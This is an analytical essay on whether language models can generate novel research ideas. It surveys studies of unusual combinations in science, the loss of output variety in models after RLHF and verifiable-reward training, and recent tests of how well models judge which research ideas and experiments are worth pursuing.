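A paper with a very familiar core and some unusual pairs was nearly twice as likely as average to be a hit. The same pattern appeared in other decades and across the 243 fields that Uzzi and colleagues examined. The hit rate was highest for papers between the 85th and 95th percentiles of conventionality.

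However, only 6.7% of papers had the best mix, so they supplied about 12% of the hits. About half the hits came from papers that were conventional and not novel, because there were so many of them.

Papers with three or more authors were novel 49.7% of the time, compared with about 36% for single-author papers, and were just as conventional. A team can add someone from another field and keep its expertise in its own. This fits the burden-of-knowledge theory of Benjamin Jones, one of Uzzi's co-authors. A language model might be able to combine expertise from different fields without a team.

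### Slow recognition

Under this method, a pair can count as unusual even if many papers have used it before. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, looked for pairs that no paper since 1980 had made, in about 660,000 papers published in 2001. They also gave more weight to journals with little in common. If COS is the similarity between the two journals' records of which other journals papers cite alongside them, then

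novelty = the sum of (1 − COS) over a paper's new pairs

COS is 0 for two journals whose records have nothing in common, so a new pair of that kind adds a full point.

By this measure, 89% of papers had no novelty. Peter Klein and colleagues wrote one that scored highly, on valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder. Nobody knew how the drug worked. Klein's team connected research on it with separate research on histone deacetylase, an enzyme that helps to switch genes off, and showed in experiments that the drug blocks the enzyme. The paper cited 42 journals, which make 861 pairs, and only nine were new. Many other researchers then studied the drug as a possible treatment for cancer.

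Wang and colleagues compared the top 1% of papers by novelty in each field with papers that had no new pairs. Over 15 years, the highly novel papers had 57% higher odds of being among the 1% most cited in their field, a chance of about 1.6% rather than 1%. They were also more likely to be in the bottom 10%. Fleming found the same combination of high risk and high reward in patents.

Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited when they counted less than three years of citations, and moved ahead only from the fourth year. Their odds of being among the papers most cited by other fields were 95% higher, but they had no significant advantage within their own field. An AI trained to predict early citations would therefore learn to reject some papers that were later among the most cited.

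### Surprise and outsiders

In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, Shi and Evans (2023) separately measured what a paper is about, using its subject keywords, and which fields it draws on, using the journals it cites. Their data covered nearly 20 million biomedical papers, about 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million patents. For each year, they used earlier work to estimate how likely each combination was, assuming that researchers tend to combine things that are popular and already close together. They treated less likely combinations as more surprising.

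Most research was easy to predict in this sense. Given a real combination of keywords and a random one, the model identified the real one at least 95% of the time.

In biomedicine, papers that cited the most surprising combinations of journals were about four times as likely as a random paper to be in the top 10% by citations. Papers with the most surprising combinations of keywords were about twice as likely. Nearly half the papers that were most surprising in both ways reached the top 10%.

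Shi and Evans also looked at where surprising papers came from. Authors with varied careers and teams with varied members did somewhat better than average. The strongest predictor was an "expedition", their term for people from one field publishing in a distant one. The most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as random papers to be hits, but expeditions had no significant advantage in patents.

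Papers that led to a Nobel Prize had unusually surprising keywords, but their cited journals were less surprising than average. Shi and Evans suggest that prize committees undervalue work that crosses fields. Citation counts may also overstate its value, since a paper that interests several fields has more people to cite it. One of their examples, a paper describing a program for searching DNA and protein databases, drew on a surprising mix of journals and became one of the 15 most cited ever, but its keywords were quite ordinary. Researchers cited it because they used the program. The Nobel papers are probably closer to what people mean by an insight, and they suggest that an idea can be very surprising without drawing on distant fields.

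Evidence on outsiders also conflicts. Undark's *The Many Perils of the ‘Pivot Penalty’* (2025), an opinion piece, describes a study that found a penalty for researchers who move beyond their established field. It attributes this to bias, though newcomers may also do weaker work at first. Both studies could be right if outsiders do well when they bring methods they already know to a new audience, and badly when they have to learn a new field.

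The measured impact of interdisciplinary research can depend on how researchers adjust citation counts. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* mentions a study of Dutch physicists in which interdisciplinary programmes had less impact than programmes at the core of physics. The gap was smaller under relative measures of impact.

### From association to method

These studies cover only papers that people chose to write and journals agreed to publish, so it is risky to infer that seeking out unusual combinations could produce breakthroughs.

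Peer review can make unusual ideas look more likely to succeed than they are. Suppose researchers have 1,000 ordinary ideas, of which 50 would become hits, and 1,000 unusual ones, of which 40 would. Reviewers publish 500 of the ordinary ideas and 100 of the unusual ones, including every future hit. The hit rate among published papers is then 10% for ordinary ideas and 40% for unusual ones, even though unusual ideas were less likely to succeed before review. Something like this filter exists. Wang and colleagues cite a field experiment at an American medical school in which evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel research proposals. Shi and Evans list the filter of peer review as a limitation of their results.

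Wang and colleagues' measure also excludes any new pair that no other paper used within three years. This removes trivial pairs but also dead ends. A successful paper may cause other people to repeat its pair. Wang and colleagues did check their main results with other versions of the measure.

A pair of journals is also a crude proxy for a pair of ideas. One journal can cover hundreds of topics, and a reference list reflects how authors presented their work as well as where it came from. Uzzi and colleagues point out that Newton used calculus to develop his laws of gravitation but presented them using accepted geometry. Modern scientists may do something similar, since Shi and Evans found that they cite journals close to the one they publish in far more than distant ones. If authors surround a strange idea with familiar references to reassure reviewers, those references may help the paper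 succeed without having helped them think of the idea.

The definition of a hit is also broad: it covers the top 5% of 17.9 million papers, or about 900,000, while the argument about AI concerns a handful. And the people who made the successful combinations usually had a reason to expect them to work, as Klein's team did when it picked an enzyme. A program that combined distant fields without such a reason would draw from a much worse set of combinations than the one in these studies.

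Some breakthroughs may require working within a single field. *The Double-Edged Sword of Recombination in Breakthrough Innovation* argues that drawing on distant knowledge can hinder inventors when they need to search locally to identify anomalies. Le Verrier noticed the tiny discrepancy between Mercury's predicted and observed orbits through very careful work within astronomy, and knowing more about other subjects would not have revealed it.

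### The main AI ideas

Nobody seems to have settled whether AI's main ideas fit these patterns. Counting journal pairs would be a poor test, because much AI research appears at conferences and as preprints. The ideas' histories allow only a rough comparison.

The transformer had the familiar core, since most of its parts came from recent neural network research. But its boldest step was to remove recurrence, and the theory that new ideas come from combining old ones doesn't obviously explain removing one.

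Scaling laws look more like an expedition from one field into another. Jared Kaplan was a theoretical physicist, and physicists are used to looking for power laws. But researchers at Baidu had already found such laws in neural networks, so finding them didn't require a physicist. A physicist's habits may still have helped with the later work.

Learning from human feedback probably comes closest to Uzzi and colleagues' best mix. Christiano's team used standard deep reinforcement learning and added a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published in 1952. Chess ratings use a similar formula. But the idea of learning rewards from comparisons was already several years old.

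For reasoning, the more unusual combination, of language models with tree search, lost to a simpler method.

On this reading, AI's main ideas mostly combined closely related concepts and occasionally borrowed from statistics or physics. Four ideas are far too few to establish a pattern, and all of them were chosen because they succeeded. A proper comparison would also need unusual combinations from the same years that failed.

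### Language models as combiners

A discovery can go unmade for years, even when the reasoning is simple, because nobody has read both sets of papers it depends on. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go cold and numb when blood vessels tighten, tend to have unusually viscous blood. No paper had connected these findings. Swanson connected them and proposed fish oil as a treatment. A small trial published in 1989 found that it helped patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease.

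A language model has both sets of ideas for almost any two fields. It must also pick out the useful connections between them, and testing the combinations it produces would show whether it can.

*Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* reports an experiment in which a language model built research ideas from pairs of scientific concepts and 100 research group leaders evaluated them. An expert's interest is evidence about which ideas deserve a test, but it can't show which would work. The approach used only concepts that had appeared at least nine times in the literature, which the researchers warn favours established topics and may miss emerging ones. They also warn that some opportunities involve more than two concepts.

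Mathematics offers a stronger test, because a proof shows whether the combination worked. The OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's geometry conjecture combined a well-known problem with an unexpected tool from number theory, which looks a lot like Uzzi and colleagues' best mix. AI can therefore make a valuable connection between distant areas at least once. How often it can do so remains unclear from this example, because failed attempts attract no attention and few other subjects have such a decisive way to check results.

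To measure how often a model's proposals work, researchers could choose a set of open problems and collect proposals from the model, from specialists and from a program that pairs each problem with a random method. They would then carry out every proposal without knowing its source. If the model's proposals worked no more often than the random ones, its wide reading would be adding little.

### A background search

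Dwarkesh Patel asked why language models that knew so much had made no major breakthrough. In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), the writer Gwern Branwen suggests that it's because they don't daydream. When people's minds wander, they occasionally notice a connection between things they weren't thinking about. A language model works only on the task it receives, and it normally can't learn from its own thoughts because its weights are fixed after training. Since then, the Erdős result has made it less clear that models have made no major breakthrough.

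He proposes a "day-dreaming loop" that runs in the background:

1. Pick two items at random from a large store of facts.
2. Ask a language model for a non-obvious connection between them.
3. Ask a critic model to score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Add the best results to the store, where later rounds can combine them with other items.

This is close to Weitzman's model, except that a machine combines the ideas. Combining two at a time may be enough, because a good combination goes back into the store of ideas, where the machine can combine it with a third.

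Gwern calls the expense a "daydreaming tax". He puts the rough upper bound, based on people, at 20 times the cost of ordinary use, though he also says a good solution might cost about 100 times as much per task. Neither figure comes from an experiment. He expects few users to pay that much for an occasional insight, but thinks developers might, because they could use the results to train cheaper models.

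A complete search would take far more computation. A store of one million facts has about 500 billion pairs. Going through them once, at 1,000 tokens per pair, would take 500 trillion tokens, more than 350 times as much text as DeepMind used to train Chinchilla.

The critic is a more serious problem. The loop assumes that good connections are easier to recognise than to make. But if one pair in a million is valuable and the critic is right 99% of the time, it will approve about 10,000 worthless connections for each valuable one. The worthless ones would enter the store, and later rounds would build on them. Gwern recognises this danger and asks whether an outside judge should review results before the system saves them.

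He also sees no easy way to narrow the search, because the most far-fetched pairs may be the important ones. Uzzi and colleagues' results suggest a way, if their pattern reflects how people find ideas and not just how they present them. A system could start from one well-understood problem and pair it with each of the million facts, which takes a million attempts instead of 500 billion. The critic's task would also be easier, since it could check whether a connection helps with that problem rather than whether it is interesting in general. The system would miss connections between facts that bear on no known problem, and someone would still have to choose the problem.

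## Does training push models toward conventional ideas?

A system that searches for unusual connections will find few of them if its language model keeps proposing the usual ones. When many answers are possible, models tend to give the same few typical ones, a problem called mode collapse. If training causes mode collapse, some of the apparent lack of insight described in the argument's third step may be a side effect that companies might be able to undo.

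### Pretraining

Pretraining rewards a model for giving a high probability to the text that came next. The model learns roughly how common each continuation is, rather than learning to always choose the most common one. If a sentence continues one way 99 times in 100 and another way once, the model scores best by giving the second continuation a probability of 1%. Anyone who draws 1,000 samples will then see it about ten times. Rare ideas therefore remain available to people who sample enough.

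A new idea doesn't appear in the training text, so the model must also give some probability to statements it has never seen. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good, who credited Alan Turing, published a result that can help estimate how much. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, and 50 of them belong to species that appear only once on the list. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 50 in 1,000, or 5%.

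Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used this result in 2024 to explain why language models make things up. In their theory, a model with well-calibrated probabilities must state falsehoods at least about as often as facts appear only once in its training data. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that discoveries come from the same supply of unseen statements. If a fraction f of the plausible unseen statements that a model produces are true, it makes

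f / (1 − f)

discoveries for every plausible falsehood. At f = 0.5 it makes one discovery per falsehood, and at f = 0.1 it makes one for every nine.

They tested the theory by training two open models to name a material from its chemical elements, its properties and a description of its crystal structure. The training examples came from the November 2024 version of a public database, and the test materials were new in a September 2025 version. The team varied the share of training examples whose set of elements appeared only once. With 16 attempts per material, one of the models named 21.3% of the new materials when this share was zero and 27.8% when every set of elements appeared once. Discoveries still increased with this share when the team held the number of different sets constant. The effect disappeared when the model trained on the same examples three or five times instead of once.

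In a separate test on unseen materials from the older version of the database, both discoveries and false formulas became more common. A "discovery" in these experiments means reproducing an exact formula that the researchers already had, which is a well-specified task. Still, the results suggest that training on rare cases helps a model produce true statements that were not in its training data, and that too much repetition can cancel the benefit.

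### Preference training

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers and then apply RLHF. In RLHF they try to maximise the reward while penalising the model for drifting too far from its earlier version. The ideal result of this training has a known form:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here x is the prompt and y is a possible answer. The probability of that answer is π_ref before this stage of training and π* after it. The reward r measures how highly people would rate the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting, so a smaller β lets the reward change the model more. The symbol ∝ means the two sides are proportional, with the constant of proportionality chosen so that the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1.

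If two answers have the same reward, training leaves the ratio between their probabilities unchanged. RLHF would therefore not favour the more conventional of two equally good ideas if the ratings depended only on merit. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that ratings also depend on familiarity. They cite psychological research in which people like familiar statements more and find easily read ones more believable. Leaving out random noise, they write the reward as

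r = r_true + α · log π_ref

where r_true is the answer's real merit and α is the strength of the raters' preference for familiar text. Substituting this into the first formula gives

π* ∝ π_ref^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true / β)

Any positive α raises π_ref to a power above 1. At a power of 1.5, an idea that was 100 times as likely as another, equally good one becomes 1,000 times as likely. A user would then need about ten times as many samples to see the rarer idea. The rarer idea would need a merit advantage of 6.9β to become as likely as the common one, compared with 4.6β if raters had no preference for familiar text.

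Zhang and colleagues looked for this preference in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and correctness rating. People tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the answer with the higher probability under a pretrained model. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another.

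However, two correct answers can differ in merit. The more familiar one may also be clearer, in which case people are right to prefer it. The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured likelihood per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The evidence that raters favour familiar text is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much this preference sharpens a model's answers.

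To see when models lose variety, the same team tested Tulu 3, a family of models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Each version wrote many continuations of each poem in a set. The variety score is 100% minus the average similarity between continuations of the same poem.

| Version | Variety |
|---|---|
| After pretraining | 45.4% |
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 20.8% |
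| After preference training | 10.8% |

Preference training roughly halved the remaining variety, as the theory predicts. But the larger drop in percentage points came earlier, when the model was learning from example answers and nobody was comparing its outputs. A preference for familiar text among raters can't explain that drop. Another possible cause, which Zhang and colleagues mention, is that fine-tuning can fit a model too closely to its examples. Some of the lost variety may also have been worthless, since a pretrained model that wanders off the subject would score well on this measure.

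### Asking for several answers

One model in the study wrote three short stories from the opening words "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman called Elara vanished and left her side of the bed cold. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the user asks the model for five answers at once, with a probability for each. The user can also ask for only answers with a probability below 10%. With this method, the stories were about a friend's email, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing in the middle of a song.

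The reasoning is that a model that favors typical responses will tell the most typical joke when asked for one, but will give a variety when asked for a range of jokes. In the poem test, verbalized sampling kept variety at around 30% after preference training, about two-thirds of the pretrained model's level. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety from the method as smaller ones.

It isn't clear how much the probabilities contribute. People rated how different the outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4. Jokes scored 1.83 when requested one at a time, 2.93 when requested as a list and 3.01 with probabilities added, so the list provided most of the gain. Poems scored 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39, so the probabilities seem to have helped more there. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for every answer, or slightly worse.

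Greater variety also made model-written training data more useful in one experiment. Zhang and colleagues had models write 1,000 mathematics questions and then trained smaller models on them. Before this training, the smaller models averaged 32.8% on three mathematics tests. Training on questions requested one at a time lowered the average to 30.6%, while training on questions from verbalized sampling raised it to 36.1%.

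These experiments didn't test research ideas. But if a different prompt can recover much of the lost variety, preference training must make many unusual answers less likely without removing them from the model.

### Verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards avoids the raters' preference for familiar text, because an automatic check decides which answers are right. It could still reduce variety by making one successful approach so likely that the model stops trying others. Researchers study this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of at least one success is

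1 − (1 − p)^k

With 256 attempts, this is 92% when p is 1%, but only 2.5% when p is 0.01%.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Suppose a model solves one problem on 30% of attempts and another on 2%, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that trained models did better than their starting models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when each had one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models overtook them. On one mathematics test, a starting model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

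A model with that many attempts might reach the right answer by guessing. Yue and colleagues therefore read the successful solutions to school mathematics problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. The starting model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution used valid reasoning. The team concluded that this training made solutions the model could already produce more likely, without adding new ones. Training on a stronger model's solutions did add new ones.

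In *ProRL*, also from 2025, NVIDIA researchers replied that the runs had been too short. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a broader set of tasks, including logic puzzles. They reported that the trained model solved some problems the starting model never solved, no matter how many attempts it had.

In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) found problems with the evidence on both sides. Results for different values of k come from the same samples, so a visible crossing between two curves can be noise. Yang tested nine public models under the usual limits on answer length, and only one narrowly met the standard for a real crossing. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models. All four showed a visible crossing, but three of those crossings failed the test.

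The limit of 8,000 tokens per attempt also affected the comparison. One starting model was cut off in 31% of its attempts, compared with 12% for a version trained from it, and most of the cut-off attempts counted as failures.

Yang then raised the limit to 32,000 tokens and used 1,060 competition problems that were not in the other test sets. Two models with 1.5 billion adjustable values, including ProRL, did fall behind their starting model, somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts. ProRL was 11.4 percentage points ahead with one attempt and 2.1 points behind with 128. Two models with 7 billion adjustable values showed no clear loss.

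On average, training improved performance even on hard problems. The loss came from 2 to 3% of problems, on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. For example, the starting model had solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts. The trained model, ProRL, solved one of them 105 times and the other never. On most problems like the second, giving ProRL up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from did not help. Yang's explanation resembles the one for preference training. If most of the starting model's mistakes on a problem were the same wrong answer, training could make that answer even more likely.

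*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a proof consistent with this result. It describes training as shifting probability between strategies the model already has. If different strategies suit different problems, any shift that raises pass@1 must make the model worse at some problem. The proof doesn't cover training that gives the model a new strategy.

Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble teaching a model new strategies, because the model learns nothing from problems it never solves. In DeepSeek's group-scoring method, for example, the training signal is zero if every attempt at a problem fails.

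In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in three rounds of training. In each round, they had the model attempt every problem 256 times to find the limit of what it could solve. They then trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit before applying reinforcement learning. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points, while their method raised it by 9.8. Two of their three tests have only 30 questions each, so a single question is worth more than three points. The teacher also supplied the new solutions, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning can find them alone.

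A company that makes many attempts and keeps the best one should care more about pass@k than about pass@1. These results suggest that standard training does little harm to pass@k on most problems but can make a few almost impossible for the model to solve. That could be a serious loss if finding a valuable research idea were one of those few. We can't tell from these tests how likely this is, because all their problems have known answers.

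Developers can also change what they reward. *PRISM* (2026) lists methods that reward rare outcomes, add a bonus for variety or encourage the model to explore. A company could also generate ideas with the pretrained model, which it still has.

### Tests on research ideas

In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared research ideas from people and AI. Forty-nine language-technology researchers each wrote one idea on one of seven topics, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. Another language model rewrote all the ideas in a similar style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing where they came from. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The AI's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility.

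These scores seem to contradict the view that training makes models conventional, but only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the system generated per topic were distinct. An idea can look novel to a reviewer who sees it once, even if the model generates it repeatedly. With so much duplication, generating more ideas does much less to improve the best one. The human ideas may also not have been the participants' best, since they ranked them, on average, only in the top 43% of their own past ideas.

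The duplicates are less damaging than they sound. Two hundred distinct ideas on one topic is more than most researchers could write, and 4,000 ideas from people would also include many repeats. Si and colleagues did not compare the system with a model that had only been pretrained, so we can't tell from the study whether later training caused the repetition. They also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old.

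In a 2025 follow-up by Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 43 researchers carried out ideas assigned to them at random. Each spent more than 100 hours and wrote a four-page paper, which other researchers reviewed without knowing the source of the idea. Scores fell significantly more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones on every main measure, including novelty, and the human ideas finished ahead on many measures. Some of the AI's apparent advantage therefore came from ideas that looked better as proposals than they did once carried out. With only 43 projects, the larger drop for AI is more certain than the final ranking.

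Reviewers can also mistake an old idea for a new one. In a 2025 study by Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi, 13 experts searched for earlier work that matched 50 research documents written by AI. They judged that 24% of the documents paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it. Whether that rate is high depends on how often human proposals would fail an equally thorough search. Copied ideas are unoriginal but not always conventional, since a model that restates an obscure paper may draw attention to a neglected idea.

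Using models from several companies may not add much variety. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. On a larger set of open-ended questions, answers from different models had an average similarity of 71% to 82%. The models may have learned from much the same web text, and some may have trained on other models' output. The study used everyday requests rather than research questions, but *PRISM* describes a similar problem in reasoning, where models repeat the same solution patterns, so drawing more samples helps less.

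The best test would be to ask the same model for research ideas after each stage of its training, count the distinct ones, and have people try out a random sample of them. This would show whether training removes good ideas or mostly bad ones. Counting distinct ideas isn't enough, because a model could produce more of them by producing more nonsense.

### Science as a whole

AI could narrow science even if the models had no tendency toward convention. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Qianyue Hao and colleagues studied 41 million papers and found that research using AI covered a narrower range of topics. They also found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Follow-on papers in research using AI engaged with one another 22% less.

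Most of the research that study examined used machine learning to analyse data, and much of it came before today's language models, so it provides little evidence about how training affects a model's ideas. The career rewards may have drawn scientists to topics that suit AI. Some of the difference in output may also be due to productive scientists adopting new tools sooner.

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at whether scientific papers became more alike after language models became popular in late 2022. They analysed the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and measured how much pairs of papers from the same year differed in their words and scientific terms. Topic variety stayed almost flat in physics and mathematics. It fell faster in the health and life sciences after 2022, but most of this apparent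 narrowing went away when the team removed 105 standard phrases on matters such as licensing and authors' contributions.

These results are compatible with those of Hao and colleagues, who compared papers that used AI with papers that didn't. Research using AI could be narrower without yet narrowing a whole field. Bekkerman and colleagues' measure might also miss a subtle change, because two random papers share so few words that their difference is always close to the maximum.

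Computer science was the exception. Its papers have become steadily more alike since 2015, although the trend slowed slightly after 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the growing similarity to researchers concentrating on deep learning and, later, generative AI. So the field was already narrowing well before language models could have suggested research topics.

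## Can models tell which research ideas are worth pursuing?

Someone has to choose which of a model's ideas to test, however varied they are. This requires research taste, which may be several abilities. One is predicting which of two methods will score higher, which anyone can check by running both. Another is choosing the next experiment on a given problem. A third is choosing which problem to work on, and it can take years to find out whether that choice was good. Researchers have recently tested models on all three, with very different results.

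### Predicting which method will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to predict which of two competing methods from conference papers would perform better. For example, it might predict which of two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules succeeds more often. They trained the model on 6,000 pairs of methods and gave it a tool that searches older papers. They tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included a method published after the model's knowledge cutoff. It was right 77% of the time, compared with about 52% before the training.

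They also gave 45 pairs to 25 language-technology researchers. Five of them voted on each pair, and the majority was right 48.9% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Counting only the researcher who turned out to be best on each topic raised this to 60%. The trained system scored 64.4%.

The system predicted only seven more pairs correctly than the majority vote did, 29 against 22. The researchers also spent only about nine minutes on each prediction, far less than most would before committing to a project. But the scoring was stricter for the model. The model judged each pair twice, with the methods in opposite orders, and an inconsistent answer counted as wrong. A model that guessed at random both times would score about 25%.

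Wen and colleagues found that the system's accuracy hardly depended on which method was newer. This matters because a new method usually beats its rivals in the paper that introduces it, so a judge could do well by always picking the newer one. They also tested the system on 33 pairs from unpublished projects, in which researchers had carried out ideas from Si and colleagues' 2024 comparison of human and AI proposals. It got 21 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would get at least 21 right about 8% of the time.

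*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result with a much smaller model. The researchers built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which list how well different methods score on a given test. A version of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters scored 77.1% after training, while GPT-5 scored 61.1% without special training. This study also required models to choose the same idea regardless of the order in which the two were presented.

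However, the training and test pairs involved different methods from many of the same leaderboards and periods. The main test was therefore closer to filling in missing leaderboard results than to forecasting. On 705 newer pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, the best trained version scored 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%.

A company choosing experiments can also use the results of its earlier ones. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected records of 2,653 experiments, mostly pretraining runs of small language models. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the effects of changes whose results it hadn't seen. They scored its predictions by rank correlation, where 1 means it put the changes in exactly the right order and 0 means its order was unrelated to the results. The correlation averaged 0.51 across five research settings without any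 records, and 0.77 with records from the same setting. Records from other settings also helped, raising the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate comparison on pretraining.

In one setting, past results mattered more than the choice of model. The weakest of 13 language models ranked the changes slightly better with those results than the strongest did without them. Letting Opus 5 reason for longer raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65. This somewhat supports the suggestion, made in reply to Kokotajlo, that developers could improve an AI's taste by showing it the results of thousands of experiments.

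Better predictions had a smaller effect on what a search found. In another test, the model picked 24 experiments over eight rounds, with 16 new candidates in each round. With records from the same setting, the best improvement it found was 15.8% larger. Wang and colleagues did not compare the model with people, and their pretraining experiments used models with fewer than 200 million parameters. Predictions that are right at that size may not hold for much larger models.

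A perfect forecast of test scores can be a poor guide to which ideas are worth pursuing. In 2014, a laboratory that used one to fund only the systems with the highest predicted scores would have chosen the established translation system Moses over Bahdanau's network, which introduced attention.

### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments when someone else has set the problem. Its eight tasks include selecting text for pretraining and predicting human preferences. The model being tested only describes experiments and interprets their results, while a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. This division is meant to separate taste from programming skill. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip.

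The researchers recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each task, with the same coding agent and the same limits, and the best human attempt became the standard. The main measure is

compute multiplier = hours the expert needed / hours the model needed

Both times are how long it took to reach the worse of the two final scores. If the expert used all 40 hours and the model reached the expert's final score in 20, the multiplier is 2.

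Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The leading models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that.

That acceleration may exaggerate how quickly taste is improving. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared final scores and ignored the computation used, they found a doubling about every 15 months, with no clear acceleration. The two measures can differ this much because progress on a task usually slows down. Suppose an expert gets 95% of the way to a final score in 10 hours and needs another 30 for the rest. A model that finishes at the 95% level has a multiplier of 10/40, or 0.25. A model that reaches the expert's final score in 20 hours has a multiplier of 40/20, or 2.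 The second model's score is only slightly higher, but its multiplier is eight times as large.

The tasks also provide quick, reliable scores, which real research often lacks. When the researchers hid the scoring method in four tasks, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and no experts attempted this version. On the ordinary version of the tasks, the people with the strongest attempts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

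*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave models more freedom. Six models read seven recent papers on language technology. For each paper, a model working alone proposed five small experiments and ranked them from most to least worth pursuing, and a team of copies of the same model did the same. A separate agent then attempted every experiment, and three AI auditors judged the results.

Of the 415 experiments, 194 met the study's standard for being sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that AI reviewers considered non-obvious. About two-thirds of all the experiments built on the paper, a quarter checked one of its claims and 5% opened a new direction.

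A model's first choice was also the auditors' favourite in 38% of the sets of five, compared with 20% for a random pick. But picking the experiment the model had written first matched the auditors' favourite about as often. The models tended to write obvious experiments first, and the auditors also favoured obvious ones. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect a shared preference for conventional work rather than the models' ability to recognise value.

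The models also estimated the chance that each experiment would pass a threshold they had set. Kanke measured these forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), so lower is better. The models scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always forecasting the usual pass rate. But fresh copies of the models that saw only the paper and the proposals did about as well, so having planned the experiments gave the models no measurable advantage.

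Two of this study's three auditors were also among the models it tested. The experiments were small, running for at most 45 minutes on one chip. The study also has no human comparison, and human researchers might rank such experiments just as poorly.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, compares how well researchers and Claude models chose the next step in real work. Anthropic looked through sessions in which its researchers had used Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher took an unhelpful detour. It showed several Claude models the work up to that point and asked each what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the step suggested by Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November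 2025, 51% of the time. This rose to 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

These numbers don't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong. On another 127 moments, when the person's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If s is the share of moments when people go wrong, a model with these two success rates would beat them overall in a fraction

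0.64s + 0.20(1 − s)

of cases. This exceeds one half only if people go wrong at more than about 68% of moments, which seems unlikely.

The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative, because both models were tested on the same moments. However, Anthropic was testing its own models and used one of them as the judge. A model that often has a better idea when a researcher is off course could still be very useful, but the researcher would have to recognise when to follow it.

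### Choosing a question

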